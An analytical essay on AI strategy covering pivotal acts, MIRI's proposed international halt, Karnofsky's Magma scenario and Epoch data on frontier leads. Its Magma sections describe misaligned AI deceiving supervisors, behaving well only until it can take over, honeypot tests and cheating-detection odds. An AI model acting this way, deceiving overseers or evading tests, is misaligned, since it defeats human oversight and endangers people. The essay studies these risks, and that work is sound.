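Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which wants a US-China deal to slow AI, argued in 2026 that a leader in AI has stronger reasons for restraint than the United States had in the 1940s. Atomic bombs were very unlikely to explode on their owners by accident, but he thinks that under current conditions, advanced AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. Atomic bombs were also little use in domestic politics, since a president could hardly become a dictator by threatening to bomb American cities. Superintelligence could help someone seize power at home, which gives citizens of the leading country their own reason to want limits.

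If Kokotajlo is right, slowing down would protect the leader too, and an offer to do so would look less like a trick. But a government that thought its AI was safe would still see slowing down only as giving up its advantage.

Other differences make agreement on AI harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead AI development, that AI already has great commercial value, and that outsiders can monitor nuclear activity more easily. The bombing of Hiroshima also showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, whereas the case that AI is dangerous relies more on theory. And once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so the Soviet Union could be fairly secure without matching every American bomb. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, so a country in second place might never feel safe.

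A leader can also help its rival to be safer without first agreeing on inspections or on who disarms first. During the Cold War, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. An AI leader could share alignment methods for the same reason. However, the companies in Gan's model responded to better safety research partly by speeding up.

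## The proposal that the first aligned AI should stop all others

Some researchers have argued that a careful project with a lead in AI should use its system to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. This would go further than the United States did with its atomic monopoly, which it never used to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. If such prevention were possible, even a short lead could have a permanent effect.

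### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the underlying theory in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project with a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate the world) could use it to create a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. His examples include a democratic world government and a set of global rules strong enough to enforce themselves, so a singleton need not be a dictatorship.

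Whether a lead of months gives the leader such an advantage depends on the speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or longer. In a fast takeoff, the leader would probably finish before its nearest rival had started. In a slow one, rivals would have plenty of time to copy, steal or reinvent the leader's work. Either outcome is possible in a moderate takeoff.

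Suppose a leader is six months ahead, and every project's capability doubles at the same regular interval. If capability doubles once a year, the leader's system is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. The ratio is 64 if capability doubles every month, and about 67 million if it doubles every week. This calculation is only an illustration, because capability has no natural unit. A system 64 times better at research doesn't give its owner 64 times as much military power, because military power also depends on factories and armies.

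Bostrom thought a government with a decisive advantage might decline to use it because its leaders disagreed with each other, were unsure what would happen, or disliked the risk. He expected an AI pursuing its own goals to hesitate less.

### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. His argument starts with a project that builds a powerful AI, aligns it, and then does nothing remarkable with it. Computer chips and knowledge would continue to spread. In 2022 he guessed that two years after the leading project could destroy the world, five others could too. If any of them built a misaligned system, the leader's care would not have prevented a catastrophe.

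Building only a weak, harmless system would not help either. Yudkowsky compares this to building a sponge, which is safe but would not stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the leader must carry out a pivotal act, a single action that prevents anyone else from causing a catastrophe with AI.

*Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, defines the term more broadly as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In one of its examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. The copies would still have to solve alignment, but a one-week lead would give them about 190 years to do it. Curing cancer doesn't count as pivotal, because other AI projects would carry on as before.

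Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this. He chose it as a slight overestimate of how powerful an act would have to be, and has said he wanted to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

He wants the act to need as little capability as possible, because more powerful systems are harder to align and can do more damage if something goes wrong. MIRI used the phrase "minimal aligned AGI" for this idea in 2017 (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-level ability across most tasks). *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that "minimal" referred to the least capability needed to end the period of danger. Some readers had thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible. MIRI was describing what it would be least surprised to see in a world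 where things went well, and was not planning to build such a system itself.

Yudkowsky thinks even this minimum is high. If a weak, safe AI could stop every other project, people could probably do so now without it, but they can't because the other projects would resist and have roughly equal abilities. The leader would therefore need a system that can do things people cannot work out for themselves, and such a system could also kill everyone if it were misaligned. Developers could not learn from repeated failed attempts at an act like burning all GPUs. They would have to align the system using tests on weaker or more restricted versions, and hope the result held when it first acted in the world. Yudkowsky considers this so hard that he would accept a system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

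Stopping dangerous AI may not require a superhuman system. The obstacle today may be that people don't agree they should stop it, rather than that they lack the ability. The governments that control the world's chip factories could close them without any help from AI.

### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes a version of this point in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI could cause human extinction, and that some project will probably build an unsafe system if nobody prevents it. But he rejects the conclusion that the first company with safe AI should shut down the others by force, whether by hacking their computers, destroying their hardware with tiny robots or threatening them.

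Critch argues that such a plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Rivals would hear of it when employees changed jobs. They would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would race harder to build the AI first. A company with this plan would also have to hire people willing to act against the rest of the world, who might cooperate badly with outsiders and come to distrust each other. If the company did build the AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop them.

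Critch offers no data for these predictions. But the effect on rivals fits the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader has less room to be cautious when its rival has more to lose from coming second. A rival has a lot to lose if it expects the winner to shut it down by force.

Critch would rather involve outsiders early. Before a company can build an AI that could shut down all its rivals, it will probably build weaker systems with surprising abilities. It can show these to influential people who doubted the danger, and those people can help regulate the technology. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to do so.

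*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) calls this kind of shared effort a pivotal process. It gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it, with the agreement of the places where they installed it.

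Yudkowsky replied that the example was less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. His complaint about the example is fair, because it involves a lot of coercion however many institutions take part. But it doesn't answer Critch's concern about who decides, or his claim that a company planning to act alone makes the race worse.

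Other readers doubted that the immune system would work. One pointed out that imprecise detectors would either shut down harmless computers or miss real threats. Precise detectors would need constant updates to recognise new kinds of AI, and a rogue system could attack the people who wrote the updates. Another reader asked what would happen if an American system detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. A company acting alone would face similar difficulties. Burning every GPU would not stop people from making more, so the company would need to keep watching the whole world.

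### Whether a slower process would finish in time

A long comment under Critch's essay defends the pivotal act by arguing that time is short. The commenter expects an AI to destroy the world within a few years of the first AGI unless something stops it, and expects careful projects to be much slower than careless ones. Every committee the careful project has to consult would then use up part of its lead. The project might finish too late or skip alignment work to make up the time.

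The same commenter argues that a project that refuses to consider a pivotal act may be less likely to cause a disaster itself but may leave the world in more danger. Similarly, when the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the potential harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. The commenter supports slowing the whole field now, and objects only to slowing a careful project once it is building and using its AGI.

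Another reader complained that "this is the UN's job" is no plan for someone who can't persuade the UN to care. But Critch's process can at least begin years before anyone builds AGI, so it doesn't have to fit inside the lead. A six-month lead would almost certainly be too short to negotiate a treaty from scratch, but a leader that found something alarming would need only weeks to warn governments that had already agreed on rules and inspections.

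A third reader suggested a trade-off between technical and political ability. A project with no political support would need an extremely powerful AI, while one backed by major governments could manage with a much weaker and safer system. Critch welcomed the idea, which implies that a careful project can lower the capability it needs by gaining allies. This is another way to reach Yudkowsky's minimum.

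### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano doubts that any project will be far enough ahead for a single act to decide the outcome. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasons that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. Many companies are trying, and each has reason to use whatever AI it has. Growth during the four-year doubling would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards, at about 19% a year.

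In such a world, the leader's rivals have systems almost as good as its own, and so do the governments that might want to stop it. Christiano argued in 2022 that aligned AI could lower the danger without a single pivotal act. It could speed up alignment research, produce convincing evidence of the risks, and take up opportunities that a misaligned system would otherwise use to grow. For example, aligned systems could repair the security flaws through which a misaligned one might spread. A lead would then add to the leader's influence without giving it control.

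Some critics think the concept of a pivotal act obscures this possibility. Under Arbital's definition, raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* objects that this distinction is artificial and encourages people to look for heroic actions, which rarely make complex systems safer. If Christiano is right, twenty improvements of one percentage point each may be easier to achieve than a single improvement of 20 points.

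But a gradual takeoff doesn't guarantee that defence keeps up with attack. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because some weapons, such as biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. One of Critch's readers suggested that a safe leading AI could protect people with vaccines, deterrence and help with cooperation, but later conceded that careless projects might outpace it if safety slowed it down. Economic growth could also be gradual for years before one company's AI systems started to improve themselves very quickly.

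### Ability, safety and the right to act

The leader must be able to stop every other project, which is plausible only if its system is far more powerful than anything its rivals can use to resist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. By the arithmetic above, six months is an overwhelming advantage if capability doubles every week and a small one if it doubles every year. Nuclear-armed governments also protect some rivals, and might treat an attack on those rivals' data centres as an act of war.

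The AI must also be able to act safely, and a fast takeoff makes this harder. If a system goes from ordinary to overwhelming in a few weeks, its developers have only those weeks to find out whether their alignment methods still work. A gradual takeoff would give them years of experience with nearly as powerful systems, but their rivals would have such systems too. The conditions that make a pivotal act possible are therefore likely to make it dangerous. Katzke and Futerman made a similar argument about a national race to superintelligence. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI could stop all others, and a 50% chance that it could act safely, should probably put the chance of both well below 25%.

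Even a leader that could act safely might be wrong to do so. It would be destroying other people's property, probably across borders, based on its own judgement that their work was about to cause a catastrophe. If its rivals' systems were harmless, it would have done this for nothing. The risk of error grows with the number of projects that might act. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to attack, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 41%. A company that could shut down every AI project would also have the power to do much else, and its staff or its government might seize that power for themselves.

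Defenders of the proposal can answer that breaking the law matters little compared with human extinction. That is a strong argument if extinction is close, no lawful method can prevent it in time, and the leader's AI will do what its developers intend. But the leader would be judging these conditions in a hurry, using secret evidence, and with a stake in the answer. The case for acting alone is much weaker if outsiders still have time to check the leader's claims.

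### MIRI's case for a halt

MIRI has changed its strategy several times. Its founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. For many years it hoped that some technical solution would deal with the spread of dangerous AI, because an effective international agreement seemed even harder to achieve.

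In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) explained why it had reversed that judgement. It had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, and a safe pivotal act requires an aligned AI. Meanwhile, the public and politicians had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. It made an international halt its main aim, which it thought very unlikely to succeed but more likely than any other plan it knew. By December, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended research on the most advanced AI.

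Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities and thought MIRI would contribute more in the long run through research, including research on safety standards. One reader of the announcement argued that the state of alignment research is weak evidence about its future, since physics looked stuck in the late 19th century until Einstein produced special relativity. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment.

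Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's technical governance team, set out the new position in 2025. They want governments to build an "off switch" (the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI work on demand) and eventually to use it. They rate the risks of losing control, misuse and war as low under a halt, and the risk of harmful lock-in as medium. These are better ratings than they gave a US national project. But they admit that a halt would be hard to achieve and is not a complete strategy.

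The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted shows what this would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries with these main rules:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed freely |
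| Owning more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect companies and laboratories far more than ordinary computer users. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the monitored chips.

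Unlike the pivotal act, the draft would have the United States give up its technological lead, in return for an agreement. Scher and colleagues accept this because, like Carlsmith, they think a leader that stops alone gains no more time than the length of its lead. They expect that even a joint American and Chinese halt would last only a couple of years unless it covered other countries too, and they think alignment may take decades. They also accept the loss of some benefits from AI, costs to industry, the risk that inspections reveal secrets and some risk of authoritarian control. They think a 10% chance of extinction would justify all this. A reader who puts the risk far lower, or expects alignment to take two years, could reasonably reject the bargain.

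Yudkowsky's questions to Critch also apply to this plan, because someone has to watch the chips and deal with countries that refuse. The draft answers them more definitely than the immune system proposal did. A council starting with the United States and China would govern the agreement, and the coalition could impose sanctions on countries that stayed out. If the rules worked, the result would resemble a singleton in Bostrom's sense, at least for AI, though governments would have created it by negotiation and could end it.

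The draft also contradicts the idea that only a superhuman AI could stop the others. Scher and colleagues believe their rules would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them today, and that only the political will is missing. But they expect prevention to become harder with time. Better algorithms let developers train more capable systems with the same computing power, so a limit that is safe now might be too high in a few years. If dangerous work no longer needed thousands of specialised chips, inspectors would have trouble finding it. A halt could therefore come too late, as Critch's slower processes could.

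MIRI's leaders still want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran the institute before 2023, think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would use a halt to make some humans much more intelligent, perhaps by copying their minds into computers, and leave alignment to them. Arbital lists both enhanced intelligence and copied minds among its possible pivotal acts. MIRI once hoped the first aligned AI would provide the time for this work, but now hopes governments will.

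## Karnofsky's scenario of a careful company six months to two years ahead

A careful company could use its lead to make its own systems safe and then help everyone else cope with dangerous ones, which would be less dramatic than a pivotal act. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, works through such a case in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). He calls his method "nearcasting", which means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived soon, in a world otherwise much like today's.

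In Karnofsky's scenario, a fictional company called Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It has six months to two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system. Magma trains its AI by having people rate the AI's work on many kinds of task. Karnofsky assumes that the most straightforward version of this training would produce systems that try to overpower humanity. He also assumes that this aim would be hard to detect, because punishing every visible misdeed might teach a system to misbehave only when it could succeed.

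Karnofsky later added a fictional agency, IAIA, whose name echoes the International Atomic Energy Agency's. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body backed by a treaty. It tracks AI projects and tries to get the dangerous ones to improve or stop. He mostly imagines an agency with little formal power, whose advice governments follow because its staff are expert and its recommendations are well argued.

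### The deployment problem

Magma must decide how and when to build and use powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close anyone else is to having it. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares it to a race in which moving too fast could cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly could let someone less cautious cause one.

Karnofsky divides Magma's problem into two risks. Action risk is the chance that Magma itself causes the catastrophe. For example, it might use its AI to try to cure cancer and discover too late that the system has goals of its own. Inaction risk is the chance that Magma's leaders decide not to build such a dangerous system and someone else does. The other developer may well be less careful, so holding back could make the world less safe.

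The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the tradeoff between the two risks. In this example, a rival's system would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and whoever deploys first determines the outcome.

| Months Magma waits | Risk from Magma's system | Chance a rival deploys first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 6 | 20% | 5% | 22% |
| 12 | 12% | 15% | 18% |
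| 24 | 8% | 60% | 33% |

In this example, Magma's best choice is to wait about a year. After two years its system would be safer still, but a rival would probably have deployed first. How long Magma waits depends heavily on what it believes about its rivals. If its leaders wrongly thought a rival had a 60% chance of deploying within 12 months, they would deploy after six months and accept a 22% risk when 18% was possible.

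The table also leaves out most of Karnofsky's scenario, because other developers could still build a dangerous system after Magma deploys a safe one. He therefore divides the scenario into three phases, and the first ends when Magma has a transformative system it can trust.

### Before anyone has a safe system

Magma's main task in the first phase is alignment. It can train several AI systems, with different abilities and incentives, to look for deception in one another. It can search for situations that provoke bad behaviour and train the behaviour out. It can also spend a hundred times the usual effort rechecking AI-written code that has already passed inspection.

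Karnofsky also suggests tempting an AI to reveal that it wants control. Magma would give the AI the chance to take over a virtual world, and promise to spend $10 million running that world whatever the AI did. Afterwards it would shut down both the AI and the virtual world. An AI that wanted control would have some reason to take it during the test, which would be a sign to Magma that its training had gone wrong. An AI that cared more about the real world might behave well in the test and hope that a later system would get a better chance.

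Some of this work takes a long time no matter how many AI workers Magma has. An AI may find and fix a particular security flaw quickly, but replacing an insecure operating system takes far longer. This is one reason a lead of months can matter even to a company that has automated much of its research.

Magma also needs very good security, to stop hackers from stealing its systems and to stop systems it doesn't trust from escaping. Ordinary commercial security would probably not be enough, since few businesses try to withstand a determined attack by a foreign government.

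To reduce the pressure from competitors, Magma could merge with one or let it own Magma shares. A rival with shares would profit if Magma won. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, this lowers the rival's enmity and allows the leader to be more careful. Karnofsky expects these deals to become easier once the leader is obvious, because companies disagreed widely in 2022 about which of them would matter in the end. The companies would have to design the deals carefully to comply with competition law.

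Magma can publish evidence that AI is dangerous and methods for making it safer, but it should keep its model weights secret. Many findings are both useful and risky to share. For example, demonstrating that an AI can break into computer networks would warn governments but also show competitors what is possible. Karnofsky would sometimes share such findings only with careful developers. He does not say how Magma would decide which developers are careful.

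Meanwhile, IAIA tries to get other projects to behave like Magma. It finds out how close each project is to dangerous capabilities and what safety tests the project runs. It can offer endorsements that help a company recruit staff or get computing power, and it can recommend that governments penalise or close a company that refuses to cooperate. It also passes safety methods between companies and helps them negotiate deals.

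### Once Magma has a safe system

At the start of the second phase, Magma has AI that is transformative and trustworthy, but careless developers are still catching up. Yudkowsky thinks the leader must now carry out a pivotal act. Karnofsky, like Christiano, thinks many smaller improvements could be enough.

Magma's systems could repair security flaws and speed up alignment research, as Christiano suggested, and could also watch for signs that a misaligned AI was active. Magma would give away its improved alignment methods, and IAIA could require every developer of powerful AI to do at least as well in safety tests as the best known methods allow. Magma's AI could also produce clearer evidence of the danger and better proposals for international agreements, which might persuade governments and companies that had ignored earlier warnings. Magma could restrict some of its products to countries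 that accept inspections.

Magma would keep making its AI more capable throughout this phase. Karnofsky wants it to stay ahead of its rivals rather than use up its lead, with each generation of safe systems helping to build the next. The two-year limit therefore applies only to the first transformative system, and the whole scenario could take much longer.

A company that stopped improving its AI would lose its advantage quickly. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 model, pointed out to Karnofsky that the effective computing power behind AI, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows at least fourfold each year. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's resources could therefore pose the same danger one or two years later. At fourfold growth, Magma's lead of six months to two years would give it two to 16 times its rival's effective computing power. Shulman concluded that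 rules which merely hold most developers back gain little time, though an extra three, six or 12 months might allow progress on alignment.

Much depends on whether a majority of safe systems can contain a minority of dangerous ones. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argued that the side with more resources usually wins. He noted that police have to obey far more rules than criminals, yet most countries keep reasonable order. The host, Rob Wiblin, replied that biological weapons might be an exception, and that a reckless group could gain an advantage by giving its AI powers a careful group would withhold. Karnofsky accepted that recklessness could sometimes help, but still thought the better-resourced side was more likely to win.

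In 2022 Karnofsky named several ways the plan could fail. Dangerous systems might do catastrophic damage even if safe ones had several times their resources. Alignment methods that worked at first might stop working on more capable systems, leaving Magma unable to keep its safe AI ahead. The careless developers might also invest more than Magma and overtake it.

### Last resorts

If milder measures were failing in either phase, IAIA could urge governments to suppress dangerous AI projects everywhere, as they have suppressed chemical weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer. Karnofsky says the methods could include cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. Magma could urge this too, and might supply technology for surveillance or enforcement. Karnofsky adds that whoever approaches a government should already know it well, because a badly handled warning might only convince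 it to deploy its own AI before its rivals did.

As a less violent preparation, chipmakers could build in features that let outsiders monitor how a chip is used or switch it off. Developers could then agree to give each other access to these features, which might let rivals slow down together without having to trust each other's promises.

In the most extreme option, Magma deploys a system that has a real chance of causing a catastrophe because it expects others to deploy something even worse. Karnofsky calls this a "true last resort". He sets a high bar for it because people naturally tend to believe the world is better off if they act first.

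Suppose Magma estimates a 20% chance of catastrophe from its own system and 40% from a rival's. Deploying first seems to halve the danger. But if the true figures are 40% for its own system and 30% for the rival's, deploying first increases the danger. Several companies could make this calculation about each other at the same time, and each could conclude that it had a duty to hurry. An independent agency would help because it could compare evidence from all of them and would have no product to launch.

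### After the danger of misalignment

The third phase begins when little risk remains that misaligned AI will take over. By then many people and governments probably have powerful AI that does what they ask, so the main dangers come from what they ask for. Developers can train systems to refuse some requests, but Karnofsky suspected in 2022 that other people could easily train the refusals away.

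He worries most about attempts to seize power and make bad arrangements permanent. If several groups were seriously trying to dominate the world, Magma might help a coalition it considered good, while IAIA tried to negotiate a settlement in which different groups governed different places. If governments still mostly respected each other's borders, he would prefer Magma and IAIA to help people become more capable and more concerned with the good of everyone, including future generations and other beings that can suffer or flourish.

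Karnofsky generally wants to leave existing governments in place, and thinks improving them is a job for the world as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with a private company helping a coalition win control of world affairs. He can allow such help in the 2022 scenario only because he stipulates that Magma is good. A real company in that position would be asking everyone else to trust its choice of allies, and people living under the losing governments would have little reason to trust it.

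### The playbook argument for careful companies

In 2023 Karnofsky described his approach to AI risk as a playbook, a set of actions that can each help even if the others fail. It included alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, better information security, and "successful-but-careful AI projects". The last is the most controversial because it means helping some companies build the technology he fears.

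Karnofsky thinks a moderately competitive company that worried more about alignment than its rivals could earn money and spend some of it on safety research. It could also try out security measures and ways of governing itself, which other companies would find easier to copy than to invent. People worried about AI could gain experience there and later become influential in government or at other companies. None of this requires a lead, so a careful company in second or third place could still be worth having.

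A lead of several months would also let the company use the first AI systems with roughly human abilities to do a huge amount of alignment research before anyone else had such systems. If that research failed, the same systems might produce convincing demonstrations of the danger. Karnofsky said in 2025 that a few months of AI research on alignment could amount to thousands or even millions of person-years of work. This assumes that the AI does the work honestly and that a lack of labour is holding the research back.

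The usual objection is that a new company makes all AI developers move faster. Karnofsky answered in 2023 that a company could keep this effect small by never releasing anything more advanced than its competitors had already released, and could probably still make large profits. His answer depends on the company being willing to hold back a better product when it is ready to sell.

In the interview, Karnofsky also denied that the AI race is mainly a failure of coordination. He said that too many of the people involved don't believe in the danger or don't mind it, and would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down. He would expect progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry. He accepted that leaving would have slowed progress more ten years earlier, but thought the delay would have been worth less then because few people would have used the time well.

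If he is right, many developers resemble the rival in Carlsmith's stag hunt who rushes regardless of what others do. That supports staying in the race, but it also makes Magma's deals and warnings less likely to work. Safety methods that require almost no extra money or effort would still be useful, because even an indifferent company might adopt them. Karnofsky particularly emphasized this in the interview, and argued that a company could achieve large safety benefits with only a small safety tax.

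He has a large personal interest in the question. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, and when he wrote the playbook she owned significant shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some readers asked him to reveal how much they were worth, arguing that a stake of tens of billions of dollars would be more likely to affect his judgement than a smaller one. He declined, and in 2025 he joined Anthropic himself. These ties are a reason to look for support from people with less to gain, though they don't make his argument wrong.

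Karnofsky called helping AI companies the trickiest item in the playbook and the one with the greatest potential for harm. Until AI is dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a company's leaders can say that they must move fast and raise money now to do good later, and he saw no foolproof way to tell which leaders meant it.

### The odds that Magma succeeds

In 2022, Karnofsky thought that nobody should be very confident about how the scenario would end, and had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. In a detailed response published the same year, Eli Lifland and a co-author were more doubtful about several of his methods.

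Karnofsky suggested that even a small increase in the chance of catching an AI could make deceiving people much less attractive to it. Lifland and his co-author replied that the supervisors must also know how often deception goes undetected. Suppose an AI gains one point each time it cheats undetected and loses two each time it is caught. If the supervisors believe they catch half of all cheating, they will expect the AI to lose half a point on average each time it cheats. If they really catch 5%, it gains 0.85 points. A much harsher penalty might stop the cheating, but it could also make the AI too cautious to be useful, unless its supervisors almost never punished honest work by mistake. The method also fails if the AI doesn't care about the points.

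They also doubted that people could reliably find the truth by judging debates between AI systems, since persuasive arguments often beat correct ones in human debates. Lifland alone was sceptical about rewarding an AI for plans that people approve of, rather than for results, because a capable system could learn to write bad plans that look good.

They also criticized Karnofsky's plan for having Magma align its own AI and then deploy it. Luck plays a part in alignment, so the most careful company may not end up with the safest system. Suppose Magma has a 10% chance of producing a fully aligned AI and a competitor has a 4% chance. If Magma's tests show that its attempt has probably failed, it should prefer to let the competitor try. Lifland and his co-author therefore proposed that leading companies agree in advance to deploy whichever system turned out to be best aligned. Such an agreement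 would make it less important for the careful project to win.

Their estimates of Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI were far apart:

| | Lifland | Co-author |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Magma succeeds | 25% | 56% |
| Where the estimate might end up after months of further thought | 10% to 50% | 42% to 78% |
| Relative loss if half the talent working on AI risk disappeared | 3% | 0.4% |

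The gap comes partly from different ideas of success. Lifland was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI that fully shared human values. He estimated the chance of getting one by adding up several routes, with 10% for some unforeseen theoretical insight and 5% for each of three more specific approaches. His co-author assumed it would be enough for AI to do what its developers intended, and put the chance of this happening without months of extra work at 10% to 60%.

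Lifland and his co-author wanted to estimate what doubling the effort on AI risk would achieve. They found it easier to imagine losing half the present workforce, so the last row of the table gives the share of the existing chance of success that this would remove. Lifland estimated 3%, which would reduce his figure from 25% to about 24.3%, and his co-author estimated 0.4%, which would reduce a 56% chance to about 55.8%. Lifland explained that success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody can change.

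These estimates are low for anyone who hopes that extra effort will be decisive, but they don't measure the value of a lead, because they compare different numbers of people and not different amounts of time. Lifland said he might have been much more pessimistic if Magma had not had a lead of at least six months and fairly cautious management. He also thought Magma was unlikely to hold off dangerous AI for very many years, though it might manage a few. All the figures are two people's personal judgements, and Lifland called his own estimate of the value of extra effort very rough.

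### The assumptions behind the scenario

Karnofsky stipulates that Magma and IAIA are both "good actors", meaning that their actions improve humanity's prospects, and that each sees the other this way. He chose these favourable conditions to describe as many helpful strategies as possible. The scenario is therefore not a forecast of what a leading company would do, and whether real company leaders deserve this much trust is a separate question.

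Without mutual trust, Magma might hide its progress from IAIA, and IAIA might treat Magma as one more dangerous project. Magma could still work on alignment and security alone, but it would have no independent check on its judgement when deciding whether to take a last-resort step. IAIA also has to exist before the crisis. In 2022 Karnofsky wanted people to begin developing the methods and expertise for such an agency, but thought it too early to push for an actual regulator.

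The plan also needs early systems that people can align well enough to use. Karnofsky was very pessimistic about a world in which AI quickly became far more capable than the people and systems supervising it, because it could then deceive them and defeat almost every test he proposed. In 2025 he added that the tests might also fail because a misaligned AI's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong and wait while people gave it more and more responsibility. Magma would then move from the first phase to the second by mistake and use an untrustworthy system to police everyone else's.

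Finally, the scenario requires Magma to have a lead of six months to two years. Lifland and his co-author suggested that leads of this length might be rare. If the lead were longer than two years, companies might have time to cooperate, and if they chose to compete instead, spying might keep the lead below six months.

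## How long leads at the AI frontier have lasted

Real leads have been shorter than Magma's, at least for released models. Since late 2024, the leading company has typically been three or four months ahead of its nearest rival, and sometimes less than two.

The best public record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

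### Who has been in front

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, according to Epoch AI, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Counting that change, first place had changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4's, at 98 days.

In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, eight of the 17 changes in the top-scoring model were OpenAI replacing its own model. A company keeps its lead when it releases something better itself, so the table uses the same data to show how long another company took to release a model that scored at least as high.

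| OpenAI model | Released | First rival to match it | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 50 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 7 |

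o3's lead was probably shorter than 31 weeks. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 12 weeks, and the scores are uncertain by two or three points. Small revisions can change which model is in first place. In June, Epoch had GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Fable 5, but by September its recalculated scores put Fable 5 ahead by 0.8 points. By then Fable 5 had been in first place for 12 weeks, with OpenAI practically level.

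### Open-weight and Chinese models

The companies in the table sell access to these models but keep the weights private. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025.

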